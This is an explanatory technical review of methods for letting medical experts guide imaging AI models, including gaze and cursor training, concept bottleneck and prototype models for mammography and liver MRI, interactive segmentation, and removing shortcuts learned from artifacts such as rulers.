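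Lee and colleagues trained a model, GazeX, on the order of fixations. GazeX is a vision-language model, which takes in an image and text and writes text in response. They used 3,032 recordings of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. For each finding, they grouped the fixations into clusters and made a short video that highlighted the clusters in the order the radiologist looked at them. They trained GazeX on three tasks: locating the clusters that belonged to a finding, following the radiologist's path, and putting the frames of a shuffled video back in order. Performance fell most when they removed the second or third task, which suggests that the order contains information a heatmap would lose. But removing a task also removes some training, which could explain part of the drop.

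GazeX learned to predict gaze fairly well. Its predicted positions correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, while a comparison model trained only on boxes around the gaze clusters reached 0.44 and 0.37. The overall similarity between GazeX's heatmaps and those of individual radiologists averaged 0.87, compared with above 0.90 between radiologists. These similarity scores are less impressive than they seem, because radiologists all spend most of their time looking at the lungs and heart. A fixed pattern over the middle of the chest might also score well, much as Harvey and colleagues' curve centred on the middle slice did on head scans.

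On a set of cases that all five radiologists had read, GazeX missed 27% of the findings and the radiologists missed 20% on average. A finding counted as real if most of the same five radiologists agreed that it was. Each radiologist therefore helped set the answers they were scored against, which probably made their results look slightly better. The researchers haven't yet tested whether radiologists read X-rays better or faster with GazeX.

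### Training on cursor traces

Five radiologists are a small group to learn from, but eye tracking is hard to scale up because it needs special equipment and readers in the same place. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a web page and a mouse instead. The 501 participants, 222 of them fully qualified radiologists and the rest in training, came from 71 countries. They read 50,312 chest X-rays, explaining their reasoning aloud and dragging the cursor over the areas they were discussing. This produced 103,592 readings, with a median of 66 cursor positions each.

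A cursor trace shows what a reader deliberately pointed at while talking, but misses the quick glances that an eye tracker would catch. The web page showed readers the original radiology report after about two minutes, so some traces may follow the report rather than the reader's own search.

Sharma and colleagues trained three copies of the same vision-language model on the same images, changing only what they provided with each image. One copy learned from the ordinary reports, one from the readers' spoken reasoning, and one from both the reasoning and the cursor positions. They tested each copy on 300 X-rays from the NIH and 300 from MIMIC, another public collection. Half the images in each set were normal. None of the training images came from these collections, so this was a test on outside data, unlike most of the tumour experiments with masks. The table shows the percentage of images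 each copy diagnosed correctly.

| Training material | NIH, normal | NIH, diseased | MIMIC, normal | MIMIC, diseased | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 64.7 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.0 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning and cursor positions | 73.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 49.3 | 62.7 |

Adding the cursor positions significantly raised overall accuracy, by 10.4 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the normal MIMIC images, where accuracy nearly doubled. On diseased images, accuracy rose by 6.6 points for NIH and 4.0 for MIMIC. The cursor positions therefore helped mainly by preventing false alarms in one collection. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model not trained on these cursor traces, scored 58.5% overall, which was not significantly different from 62.7%.

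Training on cursor positions did not, on average, bring the model's attribution maps closer to the radiologists' cursor traces. Sharma and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the traces on 300 new images, using residual correlation, where 0 means no relationship. The average over ten findings was 0.083 for the copy trained on reasoning alone and −0.004 for the copy also trained on cursor positions. Agreement improved for some findings, such as collapsed areas of lung, but fell for others, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

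Both averages are close to zero, so the maps were barely related to the radiologists' attention in either case. Grad-CAM may describe this kind of model poorly, or the cursor positions may have taught the model something other than which parts of the image to use. For example, they may have taught it when to classify an image as normal, which would fit the accuracy results.

A test that doesn't depend on maps gave a similar result. The researchers blacked out the region that showed the disease and counted how often each model still reported it. The original model did in 19.6% of cases, compared with 6% for the copy trained on reasoning alone and 4% for the copy trained with cursor positions. The difference between the two copies could be chance. Learning from human reasoning probably made the model depend more on the relevant region, but there is little sign that the cursor positions added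 to this.

GazeX reproduces radiologists' gaze, but this doesn't contradict the CheXthought result. Lee and colleagues scored the positions their model gave as an answer, whereas Sharma and colleagues scored an estimate of which pixels influenced the diagnosis. A model could learn to report where a radiologist would look and still base its diagnosis on something else.

### Hints at reading time

Sharma and colleagues also gave the cursor traces as hints to two models that had never trained on them, MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They wrote search paths into the text prompt and left the image unchanged. The paths came from three groups of readings: broad ones that reached the edges of the lungs, central ones that stayed near the middle of the chest, and narrow ones that covered the fewest areas. As a control, they gave the models random positions.

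Without hints, Qwen failed to identify any of the diseases in 124 of the 150 diseased images, and MedGemma in 88. With a narrow path, Qwen recovered 70% of these cases and MedGemma 76%. With random positions, Qwen recovered 12% and MedGemma 41%. The random positions serve as a control because a model that has failed will sometimes succeed on a second attempt whatever it is told. For MedGemma, more than half of the apparent benefit could come from the second attempt alone, and its result with broad paths (54%) was not significantly better than with random positions.

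A hospital wouldn't know which images the model had got wrong, so it would have to give hints for all of them. Hints also caused errors. On normal images that the models had already read correctly, the paths added 0.3 to 1.2 false findings per image. On diseased images where MedGemma had found at least one disease, they added 0.7 to 0.9 correct findings but also 1.1 or 1.2 false ones.

Narrow paths corrected more normal images than they made wrong. MedGemma had reported false findings in 72 normal images, and narrow paths corrected 93% of these, or about 67. They also added an average of 0.5 false findings per image to the 78 that had been correct, so they made at most about 39 of those wrong. Broad paths corrected about 42 images but added about 94 false findings, which could make the model's results worse overall.

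This is surprising, because the people who searched broadly did better themselves. Their findings agreed with the original reports in 78.2% of cases, compared with 68.3% for narrow searchers. A thorough search seems to help a person, but a model given many positions may treat each one as a reason to report something. If the gaze path comes from someone who has just read the same image, a cluster of positions over one lung may also reveal the answer to the model.

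### How pathologists search a slide

Search matters even more on a microscope slide, which can contain billions of pixels. Pathologists scan the tissue at low magnification and zoom in where something looks wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues turned this behaviour into training data in *Pathology-CoT* (2025), which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in July 2026.

According to Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better at spotting*, researchers recorded how eight pathologists moved around slides and changed magnification. Because people drift past the place they want or adjust the zoom for comfort, the researchers kept only the movements that seemed deliberate, such as lingering over one view, and checked the selected regions against eye-tracking data. For each region, they added a short explanation of why it was worth examining, which a vision-language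 model drafted and a pathologist could accept, edit or reject.

The resulting system, Pathology-o3, works in two stages. A model trained to predict the pathologists' behaviour uses a low-resolution view of the slide to pick regions to enlarge. A vision-language model then analyses the enlarged views. Because the first model predicts where to look, nobody has to navigate a new slide for the system.

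The researchers tested Pathology-o3 on lymph node tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, to find slides that contained cancer. They compared it with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that several newer generations have since replaced. Pathology-o3 identified every slide with cancer, while o3 identified 87.5% of them. Healthy slides made up 15.5% of those Pathology-o3 flagged and 53.3% of those o3 flagged. For every 100 slides with cancer, Pathology-o3 would raise about 18 false alarms, while o3 would raise about 100 and miss 12 or 13 of the slides with cancer.

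On slides from an independent collection, Pathology-o3 found 97.6% of the cancers, but 37.1% of the slides it flagged were healthy, or about 58 false alarms for every 100 slides with cancer. Some of the increase in false alarms may come from the mix of slides, because a collection with more healthy slides offers more chances for one. Zhi Huang, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the team designed the system to flag too much rather than miss cancer.

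The comparison with o3 doesn't isolate what the pathologists contributed. Pathology-o3 enlarges parts of the slide before judging them, and any sensible way of choosing those parts might beat a general model that searches badly. The researchers also trained several other vision-language models this way, and all of them improved. This is better evidence that the recorded behaviour was useful, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from where the pathologists looked and how much from the written reasons. The study did not compare the system with pathologists or test whether it helps them. In the team's next experiment, pathologists will read the same cases with and without it.

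## Can an expert steer by medical sign instead of by place?

Outlines, gaze records and cursor traces show a model where to look, but not what matters there. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vase. Highlighting the vase in a picture is enough to explain why a program detected a vase, but not why it identified the vase as Roman.

Radiologists already have names for the properties that matter in breast masses. BI-RADS, the standard American vocabulary for breast imaging, distinguishes several types of margin. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined and suggests a benign mass. An indistinct margin fades into the surrounding tissue. A spiculated margin has thin spikes radiating from it and suggests cancer. An expert can build such signs into a model by providing examples of each, which the model stores as prototypes and compares with new images.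 Or she can require the model to score every sign first and compute its diagnosis from those scores, which makes it a concept bottleneck model. IAIA-BL combines the two ideas.

### Comparing a mass with earlier cases

IAIA-BL takes the part of a mammogram around a mass that a radiologist has already found. It classifies the mass's margin and then calculates the probability of cancer from the margin alone.

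A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, copied from one cell of a training image, such as a cell that contains spicules. The program measures the squared distance d between the prototype and each cell of the new image, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

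Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A cell at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of about 2.4, and a cell at a distance of 4 has a similarity of about 0.2. The program then averages the nine highest similarities in the grid to get one score for each prototype. ProtoPNet, the earlier network that IAIA-BL builds on, used only the highest similarity. An average suits this task better because a margin runs around the whole mass, so it appears in many cells.

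The final model has four circumscribed prototypes, three indistinct ones and four spiculated ones. Weighted sums of their scores give one number for each margin type, C, I and S, and a short formula turns these into a probability of cancer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = (−16C − 10I + 6S − 155) / 100

Suppose a mass scores −8 for circumscribed, −6 for indistinct and 5 for spiculated. Then z is 0.63 and the probability is 0.65. Swapping the circumscribed and spiculated scores would lower the probability to 0.10. A radiologist can follow the whole calculation: which old cases the mass resembles, which part of its margin resembles them, and how that affects the result.

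But she would order a biopsy in both cases, because the usual rule is to recommend one whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 2%. Barnett and colleagues therefore argue that a probability alone is of little use to her, and that a model can change what she does only if it gives reasons.

### Thirty carefully marked images

When Barnett and colleagues first trained ProtoPNet on mammograms with labels alone, its accuracy on validation images was high, but some of its "spiculated" prototypes showed healthy tissue. The training did not require a prototype to come from the margin of a mass, or even from a mass.

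To prevent this, a radiologist marked the margin in 30 training images. She circled the most prominent features, such as individual spicules, and traced the rest of the margin with a line. The researchers then added a fine-annotation loss, which for each marked image is

Σ_same ‖m · A_j‖ + Σ_other ‖A_j‖

A_j is the similarity map of prototype j, enlarged to the size of the image. The mask m is 0 for pixels the radiologist marked as relevant and 1 for all others, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The first sum covers the prototypes of the image's own margin type, and the second covers those of the other types.

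A simplified image of a spiculated mass might have three areas: the spicules, the centre of the mass and the healthy tissue beside it. If a spiculated prototype has similarities of 4, 1 and 3 in these areas, only the last two count, so the loss is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. If training lowers the prototype's similarity to healthy tissue to 0, the loss falls to 1. For a circumscribed prototype, all three areas count, so a strong match in any of them increases the loss. Unlike the region losses described earlier, which apply one mask to the whole model, this loss connects the marked area to a particular sign.

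The second sum can penalise reasonable responses, because masses often have mixed margins. Barnett and colleagues show an indistinct mass with a sharply defined left edge. The prototypes for circumscribed margins reasonably responded to that edge, but the loss would penalise such a response in a marked training image.

The experts also contributed more than the fine marks on 30 images. Radiologists had drawn a box around every mass, and for images without fine marks, the loss penalised matches outside the box. Each training batch combined 75 images with boxes and 10 with fine marks. One radiologist had also labelled the margin of every mass.

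The model recognised spiculated margins better when the images included some tissue beyond the boxes. In a preliminary test on a public dataset, the AUC was 0.64 when the researchers cropped the images to the supplied boxes and 0.80 when they included another 100 pixels on each side. A margin is a boundary, so a model may need the tissue on both sides of it. Similarly, in the lung cancer study in Rome, a tight outline gave worse predictions than a loose one.

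### What the marks changed

The data covered 1,136 masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Barnett and colleagues left out 579 masses with obscured margins, which they considered a poor guide to malignancy, and 41 with microlobulated (finely scalloped) margins, which were too rare. They used 78 of the remaining 516 masses for testing.

They compared IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network. They judged the maps by activation precision, their term for the share of the highest-valued 5% of pixels that fell inside the region the radiologist considered relevant.

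| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation precision, whole lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Activation precision, marked margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

IAIA-BL classified the margin correctly in 83% of the test cases. Its AUC was about the same as VGG-16's, so the prototypes did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task. The expert's marks don't seem to have increased it. In validation tests, versions trained without the fine-annotation loss had some of the highest AUCs, but their activation precision was lower. IAIA-BL's lead over ProtoPNet therefore probably comes from averaging nine cells. Like most of the masks in earlier experiments, the expert's marks improved the maps more than they improved classification.

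The gap in activation precision is large, but the comparison favours IAIA-BL because its training rewarded matches inside the marked regions, and because Grad-CAM only estimates what VGG-16 used. The comparison with ProtoPNet is fairer, since ProtoPNet's similarity maps are also part of its calculation. Even in IAIA-BL, more than half of the best-matching pixels lay outside the parts of the margin that the radiologist had marked.

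Barnett and colleagues conclude that the other two networks rely on misleading information and should not be used in practice. They may be right, but they tested all the models on patients from the same hospital system, where a shortcut could still work.

IAIA-BL's agreement with the radiologist's margin labels also looks better than it is, because the same radiologist labelled both the training and test images, so the model could learn that person's habits. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, while earlier studies found 0.48 to 0.65 between radiologists.

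IAIA-BL's maps often covered the whole margin or the whole mass, so the radiologist still had to find the detail that mattered. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the maps more precise. It used several grids, the finest with 56 by 56 cells, so that a prototype could match something as small as a few spicules. It also added images of normal tissue to the training data, to stop the network from naming a margin by elimination.

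The team's radiologists found the new circumscribed and spiculated prototypes convincing. The indistinct ones often matched tissue outside the mass, perhaps because healthy breast tissue also has soft boundaries. The average AUC fell to 0.88, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a larger network that is harder to train. The model classified 59 of the 78 test margins correctly, but only 14 of the 25 circumscribed masses.

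Yang and colleagues also had a radiologist set a separate penalty for each combination of prototype and margin type. They say it is worse for a spiculated prototype to match a circumscribed mass than for a circumscribed prototype to match a spiculated mass. A larger penalty for the first mismatch would solve the problem of mixed margins, but the published penalty is larger for the second, so either the explanation or the published list is probably wrong.

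### Changing a sign and recomputing the diagnosis

In one case, IAIA-BL misclassified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its map highlighted the smooth upper edge but not the spicules at the bottom. A radiologist could see at once why the answer was wrong. According to a shorter paper on the same model, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), she can then dismiss the prediction. It would be more useful if she could supply the missing sign and get a new probability.

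Concept bottleneck models let an expert steer by medical sign. Koh and colleagues named them in 2020 and tested them on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. One part of the model takes the image and gives each sign a score between 0 and 1. Another part computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Training needs labels for the signs as well as for the diagnosis.

Suppose a small model for breast masses uses two signs, a spiculated margin and an irregular shape:

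logit = −2 + 3 × spiculated + 1 × irregular

The probability of malignancy is 1 / (1 + e^−logit). For one mass, the model gives a score of 0.2 for spiculated and 0.9 for irregular. The logit is −2 + 0.6 + 0.9 = −0.5, and the probability is 0.38. The radiologist sees fine spicules on the scan that the model has missed, so she sets the spiculated score to 1. The logit becomes −2 + 3 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the probability rises to 0.87. This correction is called an intervention.

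She can also use the weights to decide which sign to check first. Raising the irregular score from 0.9 to 1 would change the probability only from 0.38 to 0.40. Spiculation has three times the weight and its score is less certain, so it is more useful to check. For the same reason, a mistaken correction to spiculation would cause the largest error. Radiologists often disagree about margins, and if the lines she saw were ordinary strands of tissue, she has raised the estimate for a mass without spicules to 0.87.

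An intervention applies to only one patient. The part of the model that reads the image stays the same, so it will probably miss similar spicules in the next scan. To change that, the hospital would have to save the expert's corrections and retrain the model on them as new sign labels.

IAIA-BL has the structure of a bottleneck, because its malignancy formula uses only the three margin scores. But these scores have no natural scale. A radiologist knows what it means to set "spiculated" to 1, but not whether a raw score should be 5 or 12. Interventions would be much easier if the formula used the probability of each margin type instead.

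### Liver cancer on MRI

Liver tumours are a good test for this approach because radiologists already diagnose many of them using LI-RADS, a system with an agreed list of signs. Its major signs of hepatocellular carcinoma include the lesion becoming brighter than the surrounding liver soon after contrast agent is injected, the lesion later becoming darker than the liver (washout), and a bright capsule around the lesion. Category 5 lesions count as definite hepatocellular carcinoma, which doctors can diagnose without a biopsy.

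In 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues published a liver MRI model that they describe as interactive and explainable. Morton, in *Explainable DL MRI model shows promise diagnosing liver cancer*, reports that the team used 1,023 lesions from 839 patients at five Chinese hospitals, with boxes drawn by hand around each lesion. They first trained the model to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from other lesions, then added a classifier that identifies LI-RADS signs.

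Because of this order, the signs describe the lesion but do not affect the model's diagnosis. If a radiologist disagreed about washout and changed that sign, the diagnosis would stay the same. In the reading test, radiologists saw the boxes on the images, the model's diagnosis and its estimated probability. They could take or ignore this advice, but Morton does not describe any way for them to correct a sign.

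The advice did help both readers find more cancers. One found 86% with the model and 72% without it, and the other found 89% and 74%. Their specificities stayed at 93% and 95%. They also identified more of the major LI-RADS signs. This is good evidence that a model's output helps radiologists, but not that their knowledge of signs can improve a model.

Two studies from 2026 connect the signs to the result more closely. In *Explainable HCC Diagnosis on Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI with a Li-RADS Concept Bottleneck*, Monnin, Jeltsch and colleagues built signs inspired by LI-RADS into the network itself. This made its attribution maps substantially more accurate, and more stable when the researchers altered the images. The diagnoses were about as good as those of a comparable network without the signs.

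The system in *Evidence-based radiologist-supervised automated Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System categorization* (Xia, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) imitates a radiologist's steps. It uses a series of image-processing algorithms to look for the three signs above, shows where it found them, and combines them with the lesion's size to choose a LI-RADS category. A radiologist who rejects one of the signs can work out the new category herself, because the category follows from published rules.

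These designs let an expert correct a sign, but there is still little evidence about how much such corrections improve tumour diagnosis in practice. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the predicted signs with recorded labels, so their results show what happens when every correction is right. A radiologist with a few minutes per scan would make some mistakes, and would also have to notice which signs needed correcting.

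### Diagnosis information in the sign scores

A sign score can contain information about things other than the sign. Suppose two irregular masses have no spicules, but the model gives the first a spiculated score of 0.05 and the second 0.25. The second score is higher because that patient's breast tissue is less dense, which tends to mean that she is older and more likely to have cancer. A radiologist would read both scores as "not spiculated". But the formula above gives the first mass a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.44, so breast density affects the prediction even though it is not one of the model's signs.

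This is called leakage, and training can encourage it. Training both parts of the model together to predict the diagnosis can lower the loss by shifting the sign scores slightly according to anything that predicts cancer, including a shortcut. The explanation then gives a medical reason for a decision that partly depends on something else.

Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. Suppose the second mass is malignant and the clinic investigates any mass with a predicted probability of cancer above 0.40. The radiologist correctly sets the spiculated score to 0, but this removes information that had been helping the model. The probability falls from 0.44 to 0.27, and the clinic misses the cancer.

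Training the parts separately reduces the problem. Barnett and colleagues trained IAIA-BL's margin classifier first and then kept it fixed while they fitted the malignancy formula, so that the malignancy labels could not influence the margin scores. This stops training from building the diagnosis into the scores, but they can still carry extra information by accident. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used only those two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. None of these digits was a 4 or a 5, so the scores should have been useless, but the predictions were better than chance.

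Rounding every score to 0 or 1 blocks most of this leakage. In the example, both masses would then have a probability of 0.27. But rounding also discards real uncertainty. The probability for the mass with scores of 0.2 and 0.9 would drop from 0.38 to 0.27, and the radiologist would no longer see the model's low but nonzero score for spicules.

### Signs that are missing from the list

A bottleneck model can't use a sign that nobody listed. IAIA-BL has no category for obscured or microlobulated margins, though 55% of the masses in the original data had one or the other. It would have to assign such a mass to one of its three margin types.

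The malignancy results also suggest that margins are not enough. On 75 test masses, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. With so few masses, the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the accuracy lost to the bottleneck could be larger or close to zero. The radiologists also had more information than the model, though they were working on ordinary monitors. Barnett and colleagues point out that some of VGG-16's small lead may come from estimating the patient's age from her breast density. Age is a risk factor, but the hospital already knows it without using a scan.

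The liver study shows a larger difference. On a test set of 119 cancers and 75 other lesions, the model found 91.6% of the cancers, whereas LI-RADS category 5 included 74.8%. It therefore found about 20 more cancers, but also gave about four more false alarms. The scans may contain useful information that the LI-RADS rules leave out. However, category 5 is deliberately strict because it allows a diagnosis without a biopsy, so a fairer comparison would raise the model's threshold until it gave no more false alarms than category 5.

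Developers can respond by adding signs. Barnett and colleagues expect their method to extend to the shape of a mass with little change. Developers could also let the diagnosis use some information directly from the image, as well as the signs. This might recover the lost accuracy, but it would also let shortcuts bypass the bottleneck, and correcting a sign would have less effect. The results of Monnin and colleagues suggest that this extra route isn't always necessary, since their network diagnosed about as well with the bottleneck as without it.

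Every added sign needs labels. For IAIA-BL, a specialist had to name the shape and margin of each of the 1,136 masses, in addition to the boxes, the fine marks and the biopsy results. Monnin and colleagues avoided this work by deriving sign labels automatically from the brightness of the lesion, its edge and the surrounding liver. This is reasonable for signs like washout, which is a comparison of brightness. Spicules would be much harder to define with a simple rule. When a program generates the labels, the network learns the program's definition of the sign, including any mistakes.

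### Prototypes that match the wrong thing

Prototypes can look persuasive in a few chosen examples but be poor overall. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) tested three prototype models, including ProtoPNet, on a public collection of 3,103 mammograms. They counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of the ten training patches that matched it best contained the centre of an abnormality that experts had annotated.

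By this lenient standard, only 28% to 36% of the prototypes were relevant. Others showed normal tissue or the black background of the image, yet still influenced the diagnosis. Even the relevant ones were seldom consistent. On average, only two to four of the ten patches contained the kind of abnormality that the prototype mainly represented, although the test distinguished only two kinds, masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium). The problem did not show in the models' accuracy, as their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.79, close to the 0.76 to 0.80 of ordinary networks.

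A prototype also doesn't show how two patches are alike. The program may match a new mass to an old spiculated one because their 512 numbers are close, but those numbers could describe brightness or texture as well as spicules. Pathak and colleagues found that patches the models treated as similar did not always look similar to a person. As with the vase, a radiologist can see which areas match but not why.

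These three models learned from whole mammograms and diagnoses, without information about signs. Pathak and colleagues did not test IAIA-BL. IAIA-BL's activation precision of 0.94 for the whole lesion suggests that marks and boxes prevent the worst failures, such as prototypes of empty background. That score does not show whether each prototype consistently represents one sign, which would need the same kind of test on masses with known margins.

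Because the prototypes are few and visible, an expert can also inspect them all and delete the bad ones. Barnett and colleagues removed four duplicates from their original 15, and the AUC fell by only 0.004. Deleting a prototype that the model relies on heavily could lower the AUC much more.

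## Can an expert correct a model after it has been trained?

When a radiologist finds a mistake made by a trained model, she can correct the result for that scan or have the model changed. Correcting one scan does not change the network's weights, so the same mistake may come back with the next patient. Resetting a sign score in a concept bottleneck model and giving a vision-language model a search path are both corrections of this kind. A lasting correction changes the weights or adds a step to the network's calculation, so it also affects patients whom the model was already diagnosing correctly.

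### Redrawing an outline with a few clicks

In interactive segmentation, the expert clicks on a tumour, draws a box around it or scribbles across it, and the network traces its outline. She can then click on any part of the tumour the outline missed, or place a negative click on healthy tissue it included, and the network computes the outline again.

*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an expert correct a model's outlines in three-dimensional scans. The network receives the scan as a grid of brightness values, plus extra grids of the same size for the expert's marks. A click appears as a small bright ball in an otherwise empty grid. Negative clicks, which mark areas the outline should exclude, have a separate grid. The network also receives its previous outline. Each new mark reduces the strength of the earlier ones by 10%, so after five more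 marks the first click has 59% of its original strength.

The researchers trained the network on 64,518 scans from more than 120 public datasets, using a program to simulate the user. In tests with one initial click and five corrections, the network reached a Dice score above 0.70 and beat the best competing system by 0.11. The test datasets covered organs, knee ligaments and insects as well as tumours. The program also placed the test clicks by comparing each outline with the reference, which a radiologist doesn't have for a new scan. Clicks were the least effective kind of mark. Over a whole series of corrections, the summary Dice score was 0.72 with clicks and 0.83 with a loose loop drawn around the area to correct.

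In one study, doctors outlined 12 tumours on CT and MRI scans used for planning radiotherapy. Outlining a tumour took 635 seconds on average by hand and 179 seconds with nnInteractive, 72% less. The median Dice score was 0.794 between the assisted outlines and a specialist's manual ones, compared with 0.842 between the specialist and a trainee. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 12 tumours could detect only a large difference. The network needs about a fifth of a second to outline a small structure, so the doctors' own work took up nearly all of the 179 seconds.

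A click selects an object without teaching the network why the object is a tumour. If a radiologist clicks on a harmless cyst, the network should outline it just as it would a tumour. It can also be unclear which object a click selects. A click inside a liver tumour could mean the tumour, the whole liver, or the liver without the tumour, and Isensee and colleagues varied the training labels so that further marks could show which was meant.

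### Searching for similar tissue

An expert can also tell a system which features matter in a particular case. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google researchers tried this with SMILY, a tool that searches past pathology cases for tissue that looks like a new sample. A neural network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, and the program returns the images whose lists are nearest to the new sample's. But what counts as similar depends on the question. A pathologist may care about gland shape while the program keeps returning images with similar inflammation.

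SMILY therefore had three ways to refine a search. The pathologist could crop the image to one region. She could pick good examples from the results, and the program would search again with the average of their lists. Or she could move a slider for a concept such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grades of prostate cancer. The slider shifts the query q along a direction V that represents the concept:

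new query = q + 0.5 V

Here 0.5 is the slider's position. To find V, two pathologists labelled 100 images by the concepts they contained, and a simple classifier learned to separate the lists of images with each concept from those without it. The whole process left the network unchanged. About 20 labelled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

Twelve pathologists each examined six difficult prostate images, three with these tools and three with an ordinary search page. They rated the usefulness of the results at 4.7 out of 7 with the tools and 3.7 without, and the system's capability at 6.0 with the tools and 4.7 without. Their diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial, so the study does not show whether the pathologists' extra trust in the system was justified.

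The sliders sometimes brought in other features. At its highest setting, the slider for fused glands returned some images of benign connective tissue, whose small dots look like heavily fused glands. A pathologist doing a search can ignore a few odd results, but mixing in other features does more harm when developers use a concept direction to change a classifier.

### Removing the direction of a shortcut

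Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use concept directions to find shortcuts and remove them. The expert's part is to say which images contain the shortcut, without marking where it is. At a chosen layer, the program then compares the network's activations for the two groups:

h = average activations with the shortcut − average activations without it

The direction h can also help find more examples. The program ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly their activations point along h, the expert checks the top ones, and the program recalculates h with her new labels. For this ranking, Pahde and colleagues prefer a direction from a trained classifier to the difference in averages. With an ordinary convolutional network, the AUC for finding rulers beside moles was at least 0.99 at every layer they tried. For pacemakers on chest X-rays, it ranged from 0.70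 at an early layer to 0.98 at a later one. Some images near the top of the ranking contained a ruler or pacemaker that was missing from the original labels.

To remove the shortcut, the program subtracts part of h from the activations a of every new image:

a′ = a − λh, where λ = h · (a − c) / (h · h)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and c is the average value along h for images without the shortcut. After the subtraction, every image has the value c along h. This method, called projection, needs no retraining.

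The mole clinic shows how projection can go wrong. Suppose the network has one activation for ragged borders, which averages 3 for malignant moles and 1 for benign ones, and another for straight lines, which is 4 with a ruler and 0 without. Of the moles photographed with rulers, 90% are malignant, and of those without, 90% are benign. The average activations are therefore (2.8, 4) with a ruler and (1.2, 0) without, so h is (1.6, 4). It points partly towards ragged borders because malignant moles are more common in the photographs with rulers than in those without.

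A typical malignant mole beside a ruler has border and ruler activations of (3, 4). Projection changes them to (1.37, −0.07), which removes the ruler but also most of the evidence of cancer. It also changes a malignant mole without a ruler from (3, 0) to (2.75, −0.62), although there was no ruler to remove. If the developers estimate h from malignant moles alone, it is (0, 4), and projection leaves the border activation unchanged. This estimate requires enough malignant moles without rulers, and the clinic has fewer of these than of any other kind of case.

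### The cost on clean images

Pahde and colleagues call such side effects collateral damage, and tested for it by adding their own shortcuts to medical images. In a set of skin images, they put a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, on 20% of the melanoma photographs. They also brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. After training, they measured accuracy on clean test images, then added the shortcut to images of every class and measured it again.

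Besides plain projection, they tried a selective version that changes only images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the shortcut. They also fine-tuned the networks with two penalties. One penalises changes in the output when the activations move along h, and the other is the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, which needs a mask. The table shows accuracy for a convolutional network, VGG-16, and for a vision transformer.

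| Correction | Skin, VGG-16: clean | Skin, VGG-16: circle | X-ray, VGG-16: clean | X-ray, VGG-16: brightened | Skin, transformer: clean | Skin, transformer: circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Projection, all images | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Projection, selected images | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
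| Penalty on direction | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 0.82 | 0.73 | – | – | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Plain projection halved VGG-16's accuracy on clean skin photographs. In the endoscopy experiment with an inserted timestamp, accuracy on clean images fell from 0.97 to 0.78. The selective version avoided nearly all of this loss. With another convolutional network, ResNet50, plain projection reduced accuracy on clean skin photographs only from 0.87 to 0.82, so the damage depends heavily on the network.

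Fine-tuning with a penalty usually recovered more accuracy on images with the shortcut than projection did. Pahde and colleagues explain that fine-tuning lets the network learn another strategy, while projection only removes the existing one. The penalty on the direction also worked well on the brightened X-rays, where an expert could not have drawn a mask around the shortcut because it covers the whole image.

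These results probably show the methods at their best, since the researchers knew exactly which images they had altered. The accuracy tests used only shortcuts the researchers had inserted. Pahde and colleagues used the rulers and pacemakers, which were real, to test how well the program finds shortcuts.

### When the shortcut survives

Penalising the black circle's direction reduced the measured sensitivity of the transformer's output to h from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on photographs with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The transformer was still using the circle, so a developer who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the model was repaired.

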